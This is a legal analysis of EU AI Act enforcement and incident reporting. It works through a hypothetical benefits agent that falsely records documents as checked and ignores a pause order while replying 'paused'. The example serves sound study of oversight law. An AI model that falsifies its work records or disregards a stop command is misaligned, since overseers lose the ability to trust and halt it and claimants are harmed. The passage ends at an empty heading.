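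Regulation 2019/1020 normally gives the firm at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order. With a further 15 for correction, the agent could operate for 25 working days after the authority has finished its evaluation. At 500 claims a day, it would make 12,500 decisions in that time, and about 150 wrong ones would go undetected at the lower catch rate, compared with about 25 if the records were accurate. The authority can skip the prior hearing in urgent cases, and it should consider doing so if the city has not suspended the agent. A firm that needs months to retrain a model can still meet the deadline by disabling the affected function first.

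If the authority takes provisional measures, it must notify the Commission and the other Member States. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must also impose appropriate restrictions. If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission decides whether it is justified.

### Risks that remain in a compliant system

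Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. After evaluating the system and consulting the relevant fundamental-rights body, the authority must require measures that remove the risk. It can set a deadline, but the 15-day maximum does not apply.

Authorities will have limited use for this power against an agent that misleads its overseers, because such an agent will usually breach Article 14 anyway. The power could matter if the agent's errors are unevenly distributed. Suppose the declared error rate of one false entry in 10,000 is acceptable and the agent stays within it, but nearly all the false entries concern documents in one minority language. If the testing and documentation were otherwise sound, an authority might be unable to show a breach but could still find an unacceptable risk to the people affected.

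An authority that is sure an AI system poses a risk but unsure whether it complies faces an awkward choice between Articles 79 and 82. An order under Article 79 requires a finding that the system does not comply, while an order under Article 82 requires a finding that it does. The authority must give reasons for its choice, and the firm can challenge it. The firm's technical documentation should usually settle whether the system complies.

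Article 82, like the reporting duty in Article 73, has no practical effect until December 2027. Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk, so an authority can already open an evaluation under it. The authority can check compliance only with the rules now in force, such as the prohibitions in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50.

### Fines for failing to act

Under Article 99(4), a provider that breaches its obligations under Article 16 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those obligations include taking corrective action and informing the authority under Article 20. The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. For a provider with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million.

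For smaller firms, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a small agent firm with a turnover of €8 million could be fined at most €240,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-cap companies, a category just above small and medium-sized enterprises. It also added breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of breaches that can be fined, so a model firm that refuses to enter into the required agreement with the agent firm could itself be fined.

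Article 72 is not in the list. A provider that fails to monitor its system can still face the same fine, because Article 16 requires a quality management system and Article 17 requires that system to include post-market monitoring. Member States may also set penalties for any other infringement of the Act.

Authorities can fine a firm even if no one was harmed, though the damage and the number of people affected can influence the amount. They also consider whether the firm itself reported the infringement, how well it cooperated and what it did to reduce any harm. These factors give the agent firm a good reason to report the false entries early and to help the city find past decisions that need review. The city may not face a fine, since each Member State decides how far public authorities can be fined.

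A provider that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for smaller firms. If the agent firm answers with work records its agent wrote, and some are false, it may have misled the authority even if no employee lied. It should compare those records with an independent log before sending them.

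## What counts as a serious incident

The duty to report a serious incident under Article 73 begins only after harm occurs, unlike the duties to repair a system and to warn of a risk. Under Article 3(49), an AI system's incident or malfunctioning is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of four harmful outcomes. False records and an ignored order to pause are malfunctions as soon as they occur. In the benefits case, however, no listed harm occurs until stage 3, unless the loss of oversight is itself an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, the outcome in point (c).

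The Act leaves many of the terms in this definition undefined or vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the resulting confusion. The main official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in September 2025. The draft has bracketed gaps where some examples should be. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the text as a draft that month, and no final version appears to have followed by early October. Spain's AI agency has issued its own guide to reporting, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Spanish guide binds the courts.

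### Incident or malfunctioning

Under the European Commission's draft, a system malfunctions if any of its functions does not perform as intended, or if it falls short of the performance stated in the technical documentation. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". The Commission does not strictly distinguish incidents from malfunctions, so a provider gains nothing by arguing about which occurred.

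One function of the benefits agent is to record which documents it has checked. That function fails when the agent marks an unopened payslip as checked, so stage 1 involves a malfunction from the first false entry. In stage 2, the pause function also fails.

The agent firm might object that the software worked as designed, for instance if the agent writes "checked" whenever it closes a file. But if the documentation describes the label as a record of documents read, the agent still falls short of its stated performance. Its behaviour was also unexpected, at least to the caseworkers. The draft does not specify whose expectations matter. If the provider's did, a firm that knew about a tendency and did not disclose it could claim that the behaviour was expected. It makes more sense to ask what overseers would expect after reading the instructions for use.

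A failure within the declared limits also counts. An agent that stays within its declared rate of false entries may conform, but its function still fails each time the agent makes a false entry. If these failures didn't count, a provider could avoid reporting a death caused by a false entry because it had predicted that some would occur.

A malfunction alone does not have to be reported. The European Commission states that the Act contains no reporting duty for mere "incidents". The Commission also tries to follow the terminology of the OECD, which uses "AI hazard" for an event that is only potentially harmful. Stages 1 and 2 of the benefits case are hazards in that sense.

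### Harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment

Point (a) covers death and serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission counts life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, conditions that require a hospital stay, and psychological illness that prevents day-to-day functioning as serious harm. If the household member in stage 3 runs out of epilepsy medication, has a prolonged seizure and spends four days in hospital, that meets the threshold. If the person borrows money for the medication and misses no doses, there is probably no serious harm to health, even if the experience was frightening. In a footnote, the Commission recommends considering the scale and monetary value of harm, but point (a) refers to "a person", so one victim is enough.

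Point (b) requires a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. A two-day power cut that ends when engineers restart the grid would probably not qualify, though a death during it could fall under point (a). The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include damage to specialised equipment that is not readily available, and the loss or corruption of essential records that nobody can reliably restore.

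An AI system that misreports its work might cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. This could happen if a national benefits agency used an agent that overwrote the original payment records with false ones, and nobody could reconstruct the originals. A city benefits office is less likely to count as critical infrastructure, because the Act takes that term from the EU directive on critical entities, which covers public administration at the central government level.

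Point (d) covers serious harm to property or the environment. It probably doesn't cover a household that loses €800 a month but stays healthy, because "harm to property" more naturally means damage to things. The European Commission considers property damage serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and adds that the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test suits a burnt-out server better than a stopped benefit, which has no purchase price. The Commission also considers the effect on people's livelihoods and gives a wrongly refused loan as an example of an indirect effect, so one could argue that lost income counts. But the refused loan fits point (c) at least as well.

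When assessing environmental harm, the Commission considers its extent, duration and reversibility, and the condition of the area beforehand. At a chemical plant, for example, a control system might log a valve as closed while waste flows into a river. The false log is a malfunction, but it becomes a serious incident under point (d) only if the waste does serious harm.

| Part of the definition | Stage 1: false entries | Stage 2: ignored pause | Stage 3: payments stop |
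|---|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunctioning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome under (a), (b) or (d) | None known | None known | Serious harm to health |
| Causal link to that outcome | No harm to link | No harm to link | Yes, indirect |
| Report under Article 73 on these grounds | No | No | Yes |

### Near misses in the 2021 proposal

The original proposal would have covered the first two stages as well. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defined a serious incident in Article 3(44) as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. "Might have led" covers near misses, and "might lead" covers continuing dangers. The reporting duty in Article 62 of the proposal, the forerunner of Article 73, could therefore have applied to the false entries and the failed pause if they might have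 caused death or serious damage to someone's health. The proposed definition was narrower in that it did not include infringements of fundamental-rights obligations.

Both phrases were gone when the legislature adopted the Act in 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) sets out the national governments' negotiating position and summarizes their main changes to the Commission's text. The summary mentions clearer and simpler rules on market surveillance, but not near misses, so it does not explain why the phrases were removed.

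One plausible reason is that "might lead" could produce too many reports. The phrase sets no minimum probability, and almost any mistake in a benefits system might lead to serious harm in a household without savings. In its 2025 draft, the European Commission argues similarly for reading point (c) narrowly, warning that authorities could otherwise receive reports that require no action. The draft reflects the Commission's current view of reporting, but it is weak evidence of what the legislature intended.

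Whatever the reason, the deletion makes it hard to argue that "leads to" covers potential harm. The Commission describes reporting as an early warning system that should reveal risks "at an early stage", but that aim doesn't require a broader reading. A duty that begins only after harm can still serve it, because a report of one hospital stay can warn authorities about the same agent in other cities.

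### A failed safeguard as an indirect cause

The European Commission applies a but-for test to decide whether an incident led to harm. An incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. A human decision between the incident and the harm does not rule out causation. In one of the Commission's examples, a doctor relies on a system's incorrect analysis of a medical image, and the wrong treatment harms the patient.

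In stage 3, after a supervisor has told it to pause, the agent makes a wrong decision and reports a check it never made. The wrong decision is a cause because the household qualified, so a correct decision would have kept the payments going. The failed pause is also a cause because, if it had worked, the agent would not have processed this claim, and the payments would have continued until a person looked at the file.

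The false entry was a cause of a wrong decision if a caseworker with an accurate record would have caught the error. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, caseworkers missed 20 wrong decisions when the records were accurate and 120 when false entries misled them. Assuming that caseworkers with accurate records would also catch every error they catch when misled, accurate records would have stopped 100 of the 120 errors, or 83%. For a typical error, the false entry was therefore much more likely than not a cause.

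The share of undetected errors that accurate records would have stopped is (c₁ − c₀) / (1 − c₀), where c₁ is the share of errors that caseworkers catch with accurate records and c₀ is the share they catch when misled. If c₀ is 40%, accurate records would have stopped more than half of the undetected errors only if c₁ is above 70%. If caseworkers miss many errors even with accurate records, a particular harm is harder to attribute to the false entry. But evidence from the claim itself is better than an average. If the unopened payslip plainly showed an income below the limit, a caseworker who knew that the agent had not read it would probably have found the mistake.

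The failed safeguard matters most when the system did not make the original mistake. For example, a city clerk might type in the wrong income, and the agent might record that it checked the figure against a payslip it never opened. The firm could argue that the clerk caused the harm and the agent only failed to prevent it.

Another of the Commission's medical examples is a counterexample to this argument. A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The Commission counts this as indirect causation, even though the system's error removed a chance to catch the illness and did not cause the illness itself. By the same reasoning, a failure of oversight is an indirect cause if working oversight would have prevented the harm.

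The but-for test needs a limit, which the draft does not clearly provide. If someone in the household has a car accident on the way to a food bank, the accident would not have happened without the stopped payments, but the authority would learn little about the agent from a report of it. A sensible limit would be to count only foreseeable types of harm. Going without medication is a foreseeable result of stopping a poor household's income.

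The test is also hard to apply when several systems are involved. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes a single system, a single occurrence and one-to-one causation. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and market prices collapsed within minutes. They want the final guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can also come from interactions between AI systems.

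Their criticism is strongest where either of two faults would have caused the harm on its own. If a separate identity-checking system wrongly rejects the household on the same day that the benefits agent wrongly finds it ineligible, each provider can claim that the payments would have stopped anyway. The but-for test can handle several causes when each was necessary, but here it would lead to no report, even though either fault alone would have required one. The final guidance should treat both systems as causes.

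### Errors by people whom the system misled

An exception in paragraph 14 of the draft could cause problems when overseers have been misled. The European Commission would treat a system as having caused an incident only if people used it for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and if the incident was not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". The exception for user errors makes sense if a caseworker confuses two households with the same surname and overrides a correct assessment, because the agent did nothing wrong.

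In stage 3, however, the agent firm might argue that the caseworker made a user error, because a careful caseworker would have opened the proof of income. If that argument succeeded, a more misleading system would cause more user errors and give its provider more grounds for not reporting.

The guidance's exception for user errors should not apply to errors that the system induced. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, so providers must expect people to rely on the system's output. The doctors in the Commission's medical examples also make mistakes because they trust a system, and the Commission still treats the system as a cause. Article 3(49) has no exception for user errors, and guidance cannot add one.

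If the agent clearly marks a medical certificate as unopened and a manager tells staff to approve everything to clear a backlog, the error is the manager's. The case is still difficult, because a provider that sells to understaffed benefits offices may be able to foresee such shortcuts, and under the draft, reasonably foreseeable misuse does not rule out causation. The case is easier when a supervisor types "pause" instead of using the switch in the manual, because the provider should have foreseen that mistake.

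The Commission could remove most of the doubt by stating in the final version that an error is not unexpected if the system's output induced it.

### Deadlines and what starts them

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred. Under Article 73(2), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, it must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The article also sets final deadlines, which run from awareness of the serious incident:

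| Type of serious incident | Final deadline after awareness |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, on the Commission's reading only if it is also a serious incident | 2 days |

"Reasonable likelihood" applies to the causal link between the AI system and the harm, and the harm must already have occurred. A provider must report a hospital stay that its agent may have caused, but Article 73 does not require it to report that the agent may put someone in hospital in the future. The duty to inform the authority of a risk under Article 20(2) can cover that danger.

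It makes more sense for the 15-day reporting period to start when the provider knows about the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system. A provider might claim that it is not "aware" of a serious incident until it has confirmed that its system caused the harm, since causation is part of the definition. But Article 73(2) already requires an immediate report once the provider has confirmed causation, so the 15-day deadline would then have no purpose. Article 73(5) also supports the earlier start by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one.

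Suppose that on 12 June 2028 the household's lawyer tells the city about the hospital stay, and the city informs the agent firm the next day. The firm's final deadline is 28 June. On 15 June, it compares the agent's entries with the access log and finds that the agent never opened the proof of income. A causal link is now reasonably likely, so the firm must report immediately instead of waiting until 28 June. If the person had died and the firm had learned of the death on 13 June, it would have had to report as soon as it suspected a causal link, and no later than 23 June.

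Under Article 73(2), the reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. "Where applicable" probably refers to cases in which the deployer reports in the provider's place, but it could also mean that the firm's time started on 12 June, when the city found out. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the firm does not answer within another 24 hours, the city takes over the firm's reporting duties. A cautious firm would still count from 12 June, which would give it only one day less to report.

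These deadlines start only once someone knows about both the harm and its connection with the agent. If a false entry hides that connection for six months, the deadline starts six months later. Timely reports therefore depend on the provider's monitoring under Article 72 and on records that the agent cannot alter.

The two-day deadline for a widespread infringement might require reporting before any harm occurs. Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects their collective interests across several Member States, and it includes breaches that are only "likely to harm" those interests. Article 73(3) separates a widespread infringement from a serious incident with "or". If the agent firm sold the same defective agent to cities in four countries, it might therefore have to report the false entries within two days, even at stage 1.

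The European Commission rejects that conclusion and requires the event to be a serious incident as well. Article 73 supports this reading because paragraph 3 shortens the deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 requires reports only of serious incidents.

According to Latham & Watkins, providers that fail to report serious incidents face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 99(4) does not list the reporting duty in Article 73, but a provider can face that fine if its quality management system lacks the required procedures for reporting them.

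### Preserving the evidence after a serious incident

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, so the agent firm could inform them and install a patch later the same day.

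Retraining the model between 13 June and the day the firm reports would destroy the same evidence, even though this rule, read literally, covers only investigations that follow a report. The European Commission takes a broad view of what counts as altering the system. Its examples include updating software, changing the configuration, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

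An AI agent may also alter the evidence by continuing to work. If the benefits agent keeps notes from earlier claims and uses them in later ones, each new claim changes its state. The city can prevent this by withdrawing the agent's access to claims and the payment file, which stops the work without changing the agent's code. The firm should then copy the agent's instructions, notes and logs, and ask the model firm to keep the model version that was in use.

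Under Article 73(8), the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the firm reports on the last permitted day, the authority's first measure may come as late as 22 days after the firm became aware of the incident. The duties to correct the agent and suspend its use still apply during that time.

### Providers that already report under other laws

Article 73(9) and (10) narrow the duty for some providers that already report under other EU laws. Under paragraph 10, providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, report only infringements under point (c). Paragraph 9 applies the same limit to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties elsewhere. The European Commission gives the example of financial firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, and already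 report major technical incidents under financial law.

The Commission applies paragraph 9 more broadly to critical infrastructure. Because EU laws on critical entities and network security already cover sectors such as energy and water, it concludes that providers of high-risk AI systems in those sectors need to report only under point (c). But paragraph 9 depends on the provider's own reporting duties, and a software firm that sells a control system to a water company may have no equivalent duty, even if the water company does.

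The Commission's view also conflicts with an earlier passage in its draft. Under that passage, a provider should treat an event as a serious incident if it learns that its system caused a severe, irreversible disruption that an infrastructure operator has reported under network-security law. Under the broad exemption, point (b) and its two-day deadline would apply to very few systems. Looking at each provider's own duties avoids the conflict and follows the wording of paragraph 9.

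Neither exception is likely to apply to the benefits agent's provider. The agent is not a medical device, and the provider has no equivalent duty under another EU law to report harm to claimants, so it must report the hospital stay in stage 3.

Providers of other products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the product's own law. The draft also lists machinery, but the Omnibus has since removed it from Section A. The Commission plans to explain later how the duties fit together, and it asked for comments and examples in its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). Article 73 does not apply to motor vehicles, aircraft and other products in Section B. Under Article 73, providers covered by paragraph 9 or 10 have to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations.

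## Whether lost oversight is itself a fundamental-rights infringement

In Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident, only point (c) does not require injury, damage or disruption. It covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". If losing effective oversight is such an infringement, the false entries in stage 1 of the benefits case are already a serious incident, and the agent firm has at most 15 days to report them.

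The firm may have to warn the authority anyway, because Article 20(2) requires it to report a risk. But a serious-incident report has a fixed deadline, and the authority must respond within seven days. The European Commission's draft guidance explains that when the authority receives a report under point (c), it must also notify the Commission and the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights. Article 73 requires makers of medical-device software to report only incidents under point (c), so the meaning of that point determines whether they have to report anything under the article.

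### The argument from Article 14

The argument for immediate reporting runs as follows:

1. Union law obliges a provider to supply a high-risk system that people can oversee effectively.
2. That obligation is intended to protect fundamental rights.
3. The false entries and the ignored pause are malfunctions that lead to its infringement.
4. A malfunction that leads to such an infringement is a serious incident.
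5. The false entries and the ignored pause are therefore serious incidents as soon as they occur.

The first premise needs a small correction, because the obligation comes from Articles 14 and 16(a) together. Article 14 sets requirements for the product, and Article 16(a) obliges the provider to ensure that the product meets them.

The second premise is sound, because fundamental rights are among the interests that oversight must protect under Article 14(2). Protecting the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is also a purpose of the whole Act under Article 1(1), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke. The Act can serve this purpose even if it is mainly a law about selling products across the Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, promotes the free movement of data and is also widely accepted as protecting fundamental rights.

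The third premise assumes that there is a breach and that the malfunction caused it. The fourth restates the definition, provided that "Union law" in the definition includes the AI Act. A breach can be hard to prove from one episode, but even if the authority proves one, the argument still depends on causation and on what "Union law" covers.

### Whether "Union law" includes the AI Act

Point (c) may refer only to other laws, such as those on equality and data protection. Article 77 supports this view. It uses almost the same phrase, "obligations under Union law protecting fundamental rights", for what certain national bodies enforce, and it gives those bodies access to documents and a right to request testing. *Article 77. Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, describes them as bodies that already had this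 task under EU law, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies. The Austrian government's *Artificial Intelligence* page on Digital Austria likewise limits these bodies to areas where they had a legal basis before the Act.

These are also the bodies that the authority must inform of a report under point (c). Informing them makes sense if the report concerns a law they enforce. An equality body can do nothing if it learns that a system ignored an instruction to pause but sees no sign of discrimination. The Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 77 on the coherent application of "this Regulation and Union law protecting fundamental rights", which further suggests that the two are separate.

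There are good arguments against excluding the AI Act. It is Union law in the ordinary sense, and its drafters could write "other" when they meant only other laws, as they did in Article 2(9) with "other Union legal acts". The new paragraph in Article 77 dates from 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the legislature meant by a definition it adopted in 2024. Excluding the whole Act would also have a strange result. If the benefits agent began to penalise claimants for unrelated social behaviour, it could be carrying out the social scoring that Article 5 prohibits, yet breaching that prohibition would not count as infringing an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

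Point (c) could also be given a middle reading that includes the Act's rules on how organisations may treat people, such as Article 5, but excludes its rules on product design. This reading fits the link with Article 77 fairly well, though nothing in the wording makes that distinction. A court could decide either way, so this objection weakens the argument from Article 14 but doesn't defeat it.

### Whether the malfunction leads to the infringement

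The words "leads to" mean that the malfunction comes before the infringement, but ordinarily the infringement comes first. If the agent firm sold an agent that could write "checked" without opening a file, it infringed its obligation on the day of the sale, and the first false entry only revealed the defect. The but-for test in the draft guidance gives the same result, because even without the false entry, the firm would have sold a product that people could not oversee effectively.

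Article 14 requires effective oversight for as long as the system is in use, so the infringement continues every day. But the defective design causes both each day's infringement and the false entries.

The reply is much stronger if the system changed after the sale. Suppose the agent reliably paused on command until a model update in May 2028 and never did afterwards. The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Here that deviation made a compliant product non-compliant, so the incident did lead to the infringement. The authority could answer that a product never complied if its stop function works only when the model follows the command, which would date the infringement to the sale.

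Awkwardly, this means a firm would have to report under point (c) if its sound product deteriorated, but not if its product was defective from the start. The result is tolerable only because Article 20 requires the firm in both cases to correct the defect and to tell the authority if it creates a risk.

### What would remain of Article 20

If every breach of Article 14 were a serious incident, the same reasoning would extend to the requirements on accuracy, logs and risk management, which also protect fundamental rights. A provider would have to report almost any malfunction that showed a defect in one of them. Yet Article 20 requires the provider to correct a breach, and to report to the authority only when there is a risk. This reading would also indirectly restore much of the near-miss reporting that the legislature removed from the 2021 proposal.

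Supporters can fairly say that Article 20 would still be needed, because reporting a defect does not correct it, and Article 20 also applies to defects that the firm finds in its own documents before anything malfunctions. The threshold in Article 20(2) would be affected most, because there would be little reason to ask whether a risk goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable if the firm had to report the malfunction anyway.

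The exemption for medical devices raises a similar problem. Suppose the software in an infusion pump contributes to a patient's death. The manufacturer reports the death under medical-device law, and Article 73(10) exempts it from reporting the death again under point (a). On the broad reading, however, the manufacturer would have to report a failed attempt to pause the software, even if no one was hurt, because that would fall under point (c). Legislators who saw no need for a second report of the death are unlikely to have wanted a report of the failed pause.

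The objections from causation and from Article 20 show that a breach of Article 14 is not by itself a serious incident, except possibly where a change after the sale caused the breach.

### The large-scale filter in the draft guidance

The European Commission would exclude most breaches of Article 14 on a different ground. Its draft limits point (c) to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission acknowledges that point (c), unlike the other outcomes, does not contain the word "serious", but reasons that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents.

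The scale test does not appear in Article 3(49). Points (a), (b) and (d) each use "serious", except in the reference to death, and its absence from point (c) looks deliberate. By contrast, the OECD definition that the Commission quotes in a footnote requires "a serious violation of human rights or a serious breach of obligations". The Commission's reasoning is also partly circular, because Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", and the label cannot easily add a condition that the definition omits.

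Still, not every infringement should count as a serious incident. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and an entry in a claimant's file that says her payslip was checked is probably personal data about her. If the entry is false, the city may be infringing the GDPR as soon as the entry is made. A misspelled surname may also infringe the GDPR, but it is too minor to justify a serious-incident report. A court could therefore accept that an infringement must be significant, relying on the ordinary meaning of "serious" and the purpose of the reports.

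The draft's requirement that an infringement be "on a large scale" is much harder to defend. Fundamental rights belong to individuals, and one victim is enough under point (a). If a hiring system rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity, the draft would not require a report, even though her case may be the first sign that the system treats hundreds of others the same way. A provider often cannot know the scale until it has investigated. The final guidance would be closer to the Act if an infringement could count as significant because of either its scale or its severity for the person concerned.

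Until a court rules, the agent firm can cite the non-binding draft in defending a decision not to report an isolated case.

### Routes through specific rights

Most of the objections to the argument from Article 14 do not apply to laws that protect particular rights. The malfunction can lead to an infringement of these laws, because a false record or an ignored pause may cause the city to treat a claimant unlawfully. Point (c) does not specify whose obligation must be infringed, so an infringement by the city can give the agent firm a duty to report. Every situation in the table can arise without a wrong decision about a benefit.

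| Right | Sufficient facts at stage 1 | Sufficient facts at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | A caseworker approves a decision because of a false entry on a decisive document, and no law permits automated decisions | The agent decides a claim after the order to pause, nobody reviews it, and no law permits automated decisions |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | A claimant with a correct refusal asks for an explanation, and the city repeats the false entry | The city explains that staff made a decision, when the agent made it after the order to pause |
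| Non-discrimination | The agent leaves documents from one ethnic group unopened far more often, which disadvantages the group without justification | A supervisor orders the pause to end such a pattern, and the agent continues it |

Each row states the minimum under the legal texts. The Commission's draft would add its test of significance and scale.

### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

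Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The city's decision to grant or refuse a benefit has legal effects. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, but only the last is realistic for a benefits office. Article 22 regulates how the city decides, so even a correct decision can infringe it.

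The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely a person was to repay, and a lender refused her a loan after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, since companies could otherwise avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it, so no claimant in the benefits case would have to complain.

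A caseworker's approval does not necessarily make the decision a human one. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In stage 1, the caseworker has the authority, but the false entry leads her to believe that the agent has examined a payslip that nobody has read. With an accurate record, she would have opened the payslip herself. The false entry therefore turns a decision with human review into one that rests on the agent's output alone.

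The argument has limits. The SCHUFA case involved heavy reliance on a score, and it is uncertain whether the Court would treat a reviewer misled by a false record the same way. If the caseworker read the rest of the file and the false entry concerned a minor document, the decision was not solely automated. If she approves everything without reading it, the city infringes Article 22 whether or not the entries are true, so the malfunction has not led to the infringement. The argument is strongest when staff normally review claims properly and the false entry concerns the document that decides eligibility.

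If national law allows the city to automate its decisions, the city needs safeguards. Under the SCHUFA judgment, these include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The facts would then be enough at stage 1 only if a claimant asked for a person to review the decision and the reviewer relied on the false record.

Stage 2 can produce an infringement more quickly. Suppose staff order the agent to pause, it replies "paused", and they turn to other work while the agent keeps deciding claims. If no law permits automated decisions, the first claim it decides after the order is an infringement. Article 22 does not apply if the agent only sorts documents after the order, because it has made no decision.

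The ignored pause is also more likely to meet the Commission's scale test. At 500 claims a day, the agent would make 5,000 unreviewed decisions in ten working days. If one assessment in 50 contained a false entry, stage 1 would affect about 100 decisions in the same period, and only some of those would depend on the unopened document.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. In Osborne Clarke's text, the right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be wrong, so a household whose income is above the limit can still ask why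 the city refused its claim.

If the city replies that the agent compared the household's payslips with the limit, but the agent never opened them, the explanation misdescribes the system's role. It is clear but hardly meaningful, even though the city believes it. The article gives the claimant a right to an explanation, not just to the city's best efforts, and a false account does not help her decide whether to appeal. This weighs against the argument the city could make that it only had to pass on the information it had.

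The infringement requires a request for an explanation and an inadequate answer. Until someone makes that request, false entries only make a future infringement likely, and point (c) does not cover likely infringements. The ignored pause order matters here only if it makes the explanation false, for example because the city believes that its staff handled every claim after the order.

Article 86 is part of the AI Act, so this route fails if "Union law" in point (c) means only other laws. The GDPR offers a partial alternative. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)), and Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. In 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied",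 so an account of checks that never took place is not enough. The claimant can use the GDPR if the caseworker's review was not meaningful, and the firm can then no longer object that the obligation comes from the AI Act. Otherwise, she has to rely on Article 86.

### Discrimination

The Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) covers social protection and social advantages, which include many benefits. It prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning an apparently neutral practice that "would put" people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Because the definition says "would", a practice can infringe the directive before anyone identifies a person who has lost money.

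Suppose the agent opens nearly every payslip in the majority language but skips a third of those in the language of one ethnic minority, and records them all as checked. Even if every decision so far is correct, the minority's claims have been examined less carefully, and its members face a greater risk of error. In *CHEZ* (C-83/14), decided in 2015, the Court of Justice held that a comparable disadvantage could be discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at eye level elsewhere. The Court relied partly on the stigma to residents and partly on the fact that they could hardly read their own meters, and did not require proof that any bill was wrong.

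The comparison with *CHEZ* is inexact because the residents there experienced the high meters every day, while claimants may never learn that the agent skipped their documents. The minority might also benefit if the agent approved every claim it had not read, so an authority would need evidence that the skipped documents made refusals, delays or errors more likely. Language alone may also be too weak a link to ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15), the Court held that a person's country of birth was not enough to establish ethnic origin.

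EU equality law also has gaps. Directive 2000/78/EC, which covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, applies to employment and excludes payments from state social security schemes. If the agent skipped the documents of disabled claimants, the firm would have to look to other EU rules or to the Charter, which binds the city only when it is implementing EU law. If the agent ignored a pause and this affected all claimants alike, it would not be discrimination.

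This route fits the European Commission's draft best, because almost all of the draft's examples under point (c) involve discrimination. In one, a hiring system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. In another, a maintenance system delays pipe replacement in certain neighbourhoods because one of its variables correlates with ethnicity. The maintenance system is the closer precedent for stage 1, since the residents are harmed by worse service and not by a wrong decision about any of them.

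### Reporting an infringement before a court has found one

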